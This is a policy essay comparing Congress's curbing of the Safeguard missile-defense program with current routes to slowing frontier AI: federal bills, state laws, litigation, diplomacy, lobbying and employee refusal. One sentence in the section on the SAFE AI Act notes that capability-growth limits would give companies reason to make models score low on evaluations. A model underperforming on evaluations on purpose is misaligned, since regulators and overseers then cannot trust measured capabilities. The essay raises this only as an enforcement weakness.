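The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country one site near its capital and one near a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 to 2, and Congress then provided no money for the Washington site (Lang, 2017, *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*). In 1974 the two governments reduced the limit to one site each.

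On June 5, 1972, Laird told a House committee that he supported the treaty because, after three and a half years of trying, he had concluded that Congress would not authorize the full Safeguard system. He was defending the treaty against people who thought it gave away too much, so he had a motive to blame Congress. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), attributed to Kissinger's office, was written with the same motive and makes the claim more strongly: "We could not get full Safeguard through Congress under any circumstances."

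Earlier evidence supports Laird. In the January 1971 *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon*, he wrote that protecting the population from a small attack would take all twelve sites. He added that giving up this protection might be "a proper price to pay" for a good agreement with the Soviets. Congress had already refused the sites needed for that protection.

### How much the scientists can claim

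Safeguard probably lost many votes because of the Vietnam War. *Melvin Laird and the Foundation of the Post-Vietnam Military, 1969–1973* (Hunt, 2015) describes a Pentagon short of money for everything except the war, while critics wanted more federal spending on housing, education and health care. Safeguard also became a symbol of wasteful military spending. The columnist Stewart Alsop called a vote against it "the liberals' way of getting back at the generals for Vietnam".

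But Congress kept paying to put several warheads on each Minuteman missile, which was also expensive and worsened the arms race. The senators who refused four Safeguard sites in 1970 approved two others in the same bill. The argument that China had no missiles to defend against explains why they refused those four, while general anger at the military does not.

Safeguard also had technical problems that officials knew about. According to Spinardi, one Army analysis projected that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the administration that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little to defense. Safeguard had inherited a design intended to stop a few Chinese missiles, with one large Missile Site Radar at each base. The Army had asked for two radars per base so that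 one explosion could not blind or destroy the whole site, but the Pentagon had refused.

Bethe and Garwin had described much the same weaknesses in public. Nixon knew about them in March 1969 and went ahead with the program anyway. The weaknesses mattered once the members of Congress who voted on the funding had heard about them from someone outside the Pentagon.

Nixon later claimed that he had wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip to trade for limits on Soviet missiles. Wiesner remembered that Nixon told him this shortly after the announcement. Spinardi doubts that Nixon meant to trade the whole system away. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a complete ABM ban was probably against American interests, and Nixon kept pressing for the population defense that Congress liked least. The bargaining argument also helped Safeguard win the August 1970 vote, so it better explains why the program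 survived than why it shrank.

If the Senate had stopped Safeguard in 1969, as its opponents wanted, the United States might have had less to offer in exchange for the limits on offensive missiles that it got in 1972. The Soviets waited to propose a date for talks until both houses had approved the program, and a senior Pentagon official recalled that the Soviets worried most about American defenses.

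The Soviets, however, had their own reasons to accept limits. In April 1970 American negotiators offered to let each side defend only its capital. Kissinger apparently expected a refusal, according to the National Security Archive, but the Soviets had decided that a race in missile defenses was not in their interest and quickly accepted. According to documents in Burr (2001), *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, CIA analysts reported in August 1970 that the Soviets had scaled back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because they recognized that a determined attack could overwhelm the system. Soviet planners seem to have reached the same conclusion about their interceptors that Bethe and Garwin had reached about American ones.

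Congress cut twelve American sites to four, and the treaty then cut four to two. The scientists deserve a large share of the credit for the first cut, because they supplied the case against the China sites and had earlier helped turn the suburbs against Sentinel. Their share of the credit for the second cut is smaller and harder to trace, since that cut depended on Soviet leaders. The scientists had nearly the same arguments in 1967, when Johnson overruled them, but by 1970 senators had to vote on the program and their constituents were paying attention.

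### What private money changes

AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who have no duty to hear opposing witnesses. The 1969 bill contained $759 million for Safeguard, roughly $7 billion in today's money. Schneier and Sanders estimate that American companies are spending about a hundred times that on data center infrastructure in 2026. The government buys AI too, but a company that lost its federal contracts could still sell to other customers.

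Delay and disagreement in Congress worked against Safeguard, which needed congressional approval, but they allow AI development to continue. A new law usually needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature. In August 1969, 50 senators came within one vote of blocking Safeguard. Today, 50 senators could not force a vote on an AI bill if the other 50 were determined to block it.

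Competition makes stopping any one company less useful. If only Anthropic stopped training new models, its customers and researchers could move to OpenAI or Google. A measure that doesn't cover all the leading companies would mostly affect which of them gets ahead.

People already use AI products, too. Spinardi draws on work by William Walker, who studied why some large projects become hard to abandon. Government projects depend on political commitment, and little of the commitment to Safeguard was binding. It cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars, but almost nobody outside the program relied on it, so Congress could close it within months. A commercial technology can become entrenched as people learn to use it and buy other things that depend on it.

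AI is already entrenched in this sense. Each new customer helps pay for the next model and may object to losing the current one. Advocates can avoid part of this problem by asking for limits only on future models. A business that uses an AI system to answer customers' questions loses nothing today if the government delays a more powerful successor.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress has voted on few of the many AI proposals before it. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had an AI safety bill from Hawley, a proposed ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a planned "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Senators told Stanciuc (2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) that none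 of these was advancing. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to schedule a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Safeguard's opponents had not needed to ask for a vote, because the Senate had to take up the defense bill anyway.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious bills that had been proposed by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

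| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised version | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who would test models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
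| What the government could stop | The release of any advanced model it had not approved | A model it found dangerous | The release of a dangerous model, and growth in capabilities beyond a set rate |
| A possible way around it | Using a powerful model inside the company without releasing it | Finding a lenient evaluator, since there would be no binding federal safety standards | Finishing new models early, since most rules would start after 18 months |

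The MONITOR Act comes closest to an annual appropriation because a company would need permission for each advanced model, and an unconvinced regulator could withhold it. Critics would know when a decision was coming and could prepare evidence for it, as Safeguard's opponents did each spring.

Hashim and colleagues describe this licensing system as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A White House group called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. But a president can drop an informal policy at any time, and even under the bill the Commerce secretary would work for the president. Safeguard's critics, by contrast, could appeal to senators, whom Nixon could not fire. A licensing law would be a stronger check if it required the regulator to publish its reasons and allowed outsiders to challenge an approval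 in court.

The SAFE AI Act would cover AI work that a company never releases. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources they put into developing them. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce because the regulator would have to choose a measure of capability, and companies would have a reason to make their models score low on it. A limit on computing power would be easier to check but would not capture capability gains from better methods.

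The 18-month delay is a serious weakness because companies replace their leading models within months. The Commerce secretary would get emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, but during the delay would have to use it without the ordinary tests and standards.

The new Democratic majority in January should improve the bills' chances of a hearing and perhaps a vote. Trump could still veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. The three bills have only one Republican sponsor among them, so an override looks unlikely.

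### State laws and federal preemption

States can act without waiting for Congress, unless federal law overrides theirs. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, also aimed at a single national standard. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Like the other two bills, Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, which may be why Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

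State laws do not yet stop much. California cannot use SB 53 to keep a company from releasing a model, and a company can comply by writing a modest safety plan and following it. In 2024 the legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's data center moratorium stops only construction within the state.

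A large state could do more, because no leading AI company would want to give up its customers in California or New York. If such a state required approval before a model could be sold there, it might affect models everywhere, as California's emission rules have affected cars. Opponents would probably sue on the grounds that the state was regulating business in other states, and a company could keep using its model internally while the courts decided.

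### The Public Citizen lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced AI models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A judge could grant this without any legislature's consent. Companies usually object that if they stop alone, they will fall behind. An order against all five would address that concern among them, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

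The complaint cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. An executive risks little by agreeing with such a warning in an interview, but having done so makes it harder to argue in court that the danger is imaginary.

The plaintiffs still have to show they are entitled to sue and that building the models is an unfair business practice. Since 2004, California's unfair competition law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and the catastrophe the leaders describe has not happened. Judges may also think a decision about a whole industry belongs to legislators. If the plaintiffs win, the companies can appeal and ask to keep building the models in the meantime, or they can lobby Congress to override the state law.

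A lawsuit can have an effect before it is decided. On March 3, 1969, a federal judge refused the government's request to dismiss the Libertyville residents' case against the Sentinel site. Nixon moved the sites away from cities 11 days later, though protests in several other places influenced that decision more than the lawsuit did. If the court in the San Francisco case refuses a similar request, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about the risks of unreleased models.

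### Talks with China

No state or court can fully answer a company that says it cannot stop because China will not. The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to discuss this problem. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

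Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks. Nothing the presidents have announced so far would stop a company from training a model.

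The ABM negotiations took two and a half years and succeeded in limiting launchers and large radars, which stood in the open where each side could count them. They failed to limit missiles with several separately aimed warheads, partly because the Soviets would not allow inspections and nobody could tell from a distance what was inside a missile. AI training is also hard to check from a distance, because a satellite can photograph a data center but cannot show which model the computers are training. The tools requested in *Pacing the Frontier* matter because neither government is likely to accept a limit that the other could secretly break.

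The two governments would also have to make private companies obey an AI treaty. In 1972 the American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit. An American president who signed an AI treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it and probably a new law to enforce it, and companies could lobby against both.

Still, in 1970 Kissinger apparently expected the Soviets to refuse a limit they had already decided they wanted, and he learned otherwise only because American negotiators proposed it. China's government may or may not want comparable limits on AI, and American companies cannot find out by watching Chinese companies build it.

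### Lobbying and campaign money

Bell Laboratories, one of Safeguard's contractors, did not fight hard for the system. According to Spinardi, Bell told the government that it wanted no future ABM contracts. AI companies have much more to lose from regulation than Bell did from Safeguard's cancellation, because AI is their whole business or a growing part of it.

In October 2026 OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese investor SoftBank formed a lobbying group called the American Infrastructure Alliance. Its first task is to stop states from blocking data centers, according to *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026). If it succeeded, residents would lose their say in one of the few decisions about AI that local governments now control.

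The industry also pays for election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Hashim and colleagues cite Irwin's forecast that AI money in the 2028 election will far exceed what donors spent in the 2026 midterms.

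These companies have not gotten everything they wanted with their money. Preemption lost by 98 votes in the Senate in 2025, and it is not in the three leading bills. Campaign money may matter more before a vote, when a legislator decides whether to sponsor a bill that could attract a well-funded opponent. That effect is hard to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write.

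### The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic

The federal government can also use its position as a customer to demand fewer limits on how it uses AI. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any limits and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military work. Employees at Google and OpenAI had asked their leaders to refuse similar Pentagon requests.

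Courts have disagreed about whether the government may do this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

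The government reasonably argues that a private company should not decide how the military fights. A supplier that could change a model's behavior during a war would worry any commander. But the ruling's reasoning could apply to almost any company that builds limits into its models and can still update them. Other companies that want Pentagon contracts can see what Anthropic lost by setting conditions.

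The dispute also shows how little a frontier AI company depends on government money. Anthropic has continued to train and release models since the designation. Safeguard's contractors, by contrast, would have had no other customer for the system if Congress had refused to buy it.

On the disputed uses of AI, however, Congress has the same power it had in 1970. It pays for the military's AI and passes a defense bill every year. An amendment could bar the Pentagon from spending money on mass surveillance of Americans or on weapons that choose targets without human approval, whichever company supplied the model. Anthropic would then not have to win these limits in a contract, and a rival could not get the work by dropping them.

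## Pressure from employees inside the companies

Safeguard depended on engineers at Bell Laboratories and other contractors, but there is little sign that many of them ever refused to build it. The ABM's critics concentrated on the people who would decide whether to deploy it. Employees at AI companies have tried refusal more often. A staff revolt helped push Google out of a Pentagon project in 2018, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff got their chief executive reinstated by threatening to leave. Protests in 2026 have achieved less, and the companies' own models now do much of the work that employees could threaten to stop.

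### The research stoppage of March 4, 1969

In November 1968 three physics graduate students at MIT discussed over dinner what they could do about the military's use of science, then founded the Science Action Coordinating Committee and called for a research strike. Kurt Gottfried, a visiting professor, rewrote their statement into a form that senior colleagues might accept, according to EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*. Fifty senior professors signed it, including the heads of the biology, chemistry and physics departments (Union of Concerned Scientists, *1968 MIT Faculty Statement*, 1968). The signers wrote that a few eminent men had "tried but largely failed to stem the tide from within the government". They opposed the ABM and asked everyone at MIT to stop research on March 4 for a day of public discussion. Their group became the Union of Concerned Scientists.

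Some of those involved thought the word "strike" was too confrontational, and Inside Higher Ed reports that the professors' statement called it a one-day research stoppage instead. The professors then persuaded MIT's administration to endorse the day. A book review from *Science*, reprinted by Bunk, argues that this took away most of the protest's force, since students could now just attend an approved event.

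Groups at 40 or more colleges and universities took part in the research stoppage, according to Physics Today's April 1969 report, *Research Stoppage Focuses On National Science Goals*. The Michigan Daily reported that about half of MIT's 7,400 students attended, but MIT's public relations office said research seemed to be continuing "at a close to normal level". At Argonne, 80 of the 1,200 scientists protested against the stoppage by working double shifts to make up for research lost elsewhere, though some of them may also have disliked the ABM.

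Eighteen MIT professors, led by the physicist Jerrold Zacharias, supported the discussion but objected to stopping work. They said a stoppage implied that the research was antisocial, when very little at MIT was. They also said research takes years and can't be turned on and off like a faucet. Both objections help explain why the stoppage could not delay Sentinel. Most of the people who took the day off were not building missiles, and the people building them worked for the Army's contractors.

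The contractors could probably have replaced a few defectors as well. In January 1960, the job placement service at the physicists' annual meeting drew 333 job seekers and 211 employers. In January 1969, it drew 1,285 job seekers and only 167 employers. Fewer than 5 percent of those physicists were unemployed, and a missile program needs engineers more than physicists, but physicists who withheld their skills were plainly becoming easier to replace.

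The organizers got the national publicity they had wanted. Congressman George Brown told the MIT audience that the power structure "responds only to power, not to sweet reason". He meant political power, which the Union of Concerned Scientists went on to seek by trying to influence public policy, rather than by organizing the people who built weapons.

### Belfield on experts and scarce workers

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) that AI researchers won several disputes in the 2010s because they have two kinds of power. The first comes from being a community of experts with shared beliefs about their subject. Officials listen to them when an issue is new, technical and uncertain, as they did to the scientists and strategists behind the 1972 ABM Treaty. The second comes from their jobs, because most AI researchers are employees whom companies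 find hard to replace.

Belfield defines employees as having strong bargaining power if a failure to agree would hurt the company much more than it would hurt them. He thought most conditions favored AI staff in 2020. Their companies' products needed constant maintenance, and consumer companies such as Google worried about public opinion. Replacements were scarce, although estimates of the number of qualified people ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. Staff also seemed willing to act. In a small British survey, 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. The main conditions against them were the lack of unions and the confidentiality agreements that kept people from speaking.

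Employees who resign can no longer threaten to quit, but they keep any influence they have as experts. Bethe could criticize the ABM for as long as people believed he understood it. Belfield expected employees' bargaining power to fall if universities trained many more researchers, or if companies moved from research to more routine work, though he thought demand might rise fast enough to make up for the new graduates.

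### Project Maven

Belfield's best example is Project Maven, in which Google built AI to analyze drone surveillance footage for the Pentagon. Google's part became public in March 2018. In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing it, and several people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud computing contract.

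Google could grant the demand at little cost because it earned nearly all of its money elsewhere. The signers could also have found jobs at other companies. Belfield adds that Google's managers and the Pentagon seem to have thought the deal needed only their agreement, and had not prepared for employees who could block it.

The employees kept Google out of Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir, a data analysis company that has always sought military work. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. The protest succeeded for several years if its aim was to keep Google's researchers from working on drone targeting, but as an attempt to stop the Pentagon from using AI this way, it mostly moved the work to other companies.

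### The letter that brought Altman back

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. As a nonprofit board, it owed its duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who came. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of mass departures ended the attempt to remove Altman. He was back in five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

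The OpenAI staff's revolt against Altman's removal is the strongest use of staff power in the industry so far, and it was directed at the board that was supposed to oversee the company. OpenAI had given a nonprofit board control so that directors could overrule commercial interests. The directors had explained little, so employees had few reasons to take their side and many to fear for the company. Altman's removal also put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees may have sincerely thought the board was wrong. But the case weakens the hope that staff will restrain a company, because nearly all of them opposed the board's attempt to do so.

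Several conditions made the threat credible. Almost all the staff signed, so the company could not have continued with those who remained. They could move together to another employer that had the computing power they needed, and the board could meet their demand in an afternoon. A demand to slow AI development would lack most of these advantages, because a rival that hired the protesting employees would want them to keep developing AI.

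### Former employees against the restructuring

When OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control over its business, the organized opposition came from former employees. In April 2025 twelve of them asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Goldman 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). The judge refused, saying that the brief contained factual claims and did not help with the legal questions before her.

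Later that month more than 30 people, nine of them former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene (Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). In May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In October it completed a restructuring that gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the shares in a conventional company and the right to appoint that company's directors.

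The former employees had no work to withhold, so they could only supply arguments and firsthand knowledge to officials with legal authority over a charity's assets, much as York and Wiesner did for senators who had votes. Both attorneys general were already examining the plan before the letter, so it is hard to say how much the signers added. The outcome was also a compromise, since investors got the ordinary shares they wanted. Still, the signers got a hearing after giving up all their bargaining power, because officials outside the company could block the plan.

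### The military letters of 2026

In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, employees of Google and OpenAI wrote a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to keep to the limits Anthropic wanted on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Decoder counted about 225 signatures early on, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported nearly a thousand. According to Fortune (2026), some employees of the rival companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity.

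The joint letter was a sensible answer to the problem with Maven. If staff at only one company refuse, the Pentagon can go to another, but it would have trouble replacing all the leading developers. But OpenAI soon made its own agreement allowing any lawful use. At least one senior employee, the head of hardware and robotics, resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

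In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's contract terms. A lawyer at LawAI told her that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not, but he warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract. The protest inside OpenAI may therefore have improved the terms, but its effect can't be separated from those of the customer boycott and bad press that accompanied it.

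Google conceded less when, in April, more than 580 employees, including 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web. Google signed an agreement anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. The letter eventually drew about a thousand names. The signers made up about half a percent of the parent company's roughly 190,000 employees in 2026, down from roughly 3.5 percent of about 85,000 in 2018.

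Google may have caused part of the fall. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company afterward shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A Google DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the deal or the letter against it. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and that the government had punished Anthropic for refusing. Management therefore had much more to lose by giving way to employees than it had in 2018.

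Staff at OpenAI had more success with a smaller demand. In May they pressed the company to explain its links to the political fund Leading the Future, to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1 OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the fund. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, reports that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed it for employees. OpenAI gave up little by publishing the post, which may overstate the company's distance from the fund. Transformer found that one of the fund's operatives had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say".

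Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven OpenAI employees also gave more than $215,000 to a group that supports stricter rules. They gave an average of about $30,000 each, more than most people could give, but the total was only about 0.2% of the $100 million promised to the other side.

Many more employees have been willing to address the government than to confront their employer. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the roughly 1,200 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief scientist had signed too, so the petition was a safe way to express a worry. It put no pressure on the company, because the signers did not threaten to stop doing anything.

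### The union at Google DeepMind

Some of Google DeepMind's London staff now want a union, which would address the weakness Belfield identified in 2020. They want Google to end military use of its AI by Israel and the United States, restore its pledge on weapons, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Middle East Eye reported in May that DeepMind staff were considering "research strikes". These would come much closer to a real strike than March 4 did, because the people stopping work would be the ones building the technology.

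In an internal vote at Google DeepMind this spring, 98 percent supported unionizing, but only members of the Communication Workers Union took part. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). On November 12, two unions asked a government committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Steinhorn expects a vote soon among about 1,200 people (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

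Winning the ballot would not by itself give staff a say over military contracts, because the British procedure obliges an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holiday. Google would have to agree separately to discuss the right to refuse a project, though staff who already bargain together would be better placed to insist that it do so. American employees start from a weaker position, since American labor law protects strikes over pay and working conditions much more clearly than strikes over who may use a product.

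### When the models do the work

Technology workers were losing leverage before AI could do much of their work. JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, two organizers interviewed in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), date the change to 2022, when higher interest rates made companies cut costs and some executives decided to punish activism. They also doubt that an ordinary strike hurts a software company much. When the technology staff of the New York Times struck on Election Day, the paper kept operating. A frontier AI company's products would probably keep running through a short strike too, which counts against Belfield's point about maintenance.

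Automation could further reduce that leverage. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

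How much this weakens the staff depends on whether the models need the particular people who refuse. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers stop work and the other 700 carry on as before:

| Share of the research led by models | Research that continues if the models can manage without the 300 | Research that continues if the models need the 300 to supervise their share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 percent | 70 percent |
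| 26 percent | 78 percent | 70 percent |
| 80 percent | 94 percent | 70 percent |

At August's level of automation, a strike would lose only about a quarter of its effect, even if the models needed no help from the strikers. At 80 percent automation, it would lose most of its effect. But if the models still need supervision and the other 700 have no time to provide it, the strike would do as much damage as before.

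Automation could make some employees more powerful. An engineer who directs 45 times as much code is harder to replace if nobody else understands that code. A company may come to depend on a few dozen people who can tell whether a model's research is sound or why a training run is failing, and they can organize more easily than a thousand people can. In 2025 Meta was still offering a few AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, so employers clearly did not think such people were easy to replace. However, a company can also win over a small group more easily with money, and it chooses who belongs to that group.

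If people at the companies check AI-written code as carelessly as Coxon told the New York City Council they do, a company loses little when the checkers walk out, at least until something goes wrong. If the SAFE AI Act's requirement of meaningful human oversight came into force, a company could not lawfully continue some research without qualified people to supervise it, so their refusal to do so would put more pressure on the company.

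### Shares, replacements and rivals

Pay in company shares has made some researchers rich enough to quit and live without a salary. But it also discourages refusal, because staff who leave usually lose any shares they have not yet received, and a strike that hurts the company lowers the value of the shares they own. In 2023 the employees' demand served their financial interest. Delaying a profitable model could make every employee poorer, so it would be surprising if 90 percent signed a letter asking OpenAI to do that.

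A company can also give the work to colleagues who don't object. This is a particular danger when only the most safety-minded people refuse, or when they take Bengio's advice and leave. The company then has fewer people who would complain about the next project. Refusal is more effective when it includes people who have no strong views on AI risk but run something essential, such as the computing clusters.

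An employee who moves to a rival hurts the employer but may do nothing for the cause. A Google researcher who quit over the Pentagon contract would have found few large American developers without a similar one. Threatening to leave for a rival is useful if the rival behaves better on the disputed point, because the company would lose staff to a competitor over its own conduct. The threat is nearly useless against a practice that all the companies share, such as training ever more capable models, unless staff at several of them refuse at the same time.

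Collective refusal is therefore most likely to change a decision when the company controls the matter, can concede without losing much, and cannot quickly finish the work without the people refusing. Staff might plausibly insist that outside evaluators test a model before its release, or that the company keep complete records of what its agents do. Preparing a release depends on a few people, and a delay of several weeks matters to a company whose rivals replace their models within months. If employees at one company demand that it abandon military work or stop training frontier models, they will probably only shift the work to other companies, as happened with Maven. Some may still refuse because they do not want to take part, which is a good enough reason for an individual but will not stop the project.

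Staff who expect models to take over more of their work have reason to seek lasting terms now. Google's 2018 principles did not last because Google had written them alone and could delete them without anyone else's consent. DeepMind's staff want a right to refuse projects, which would be harder to remove if it were part of a collective agreement. Even then, it would protect only the person who refuses, and Google could still give the project to someone else or to a model.
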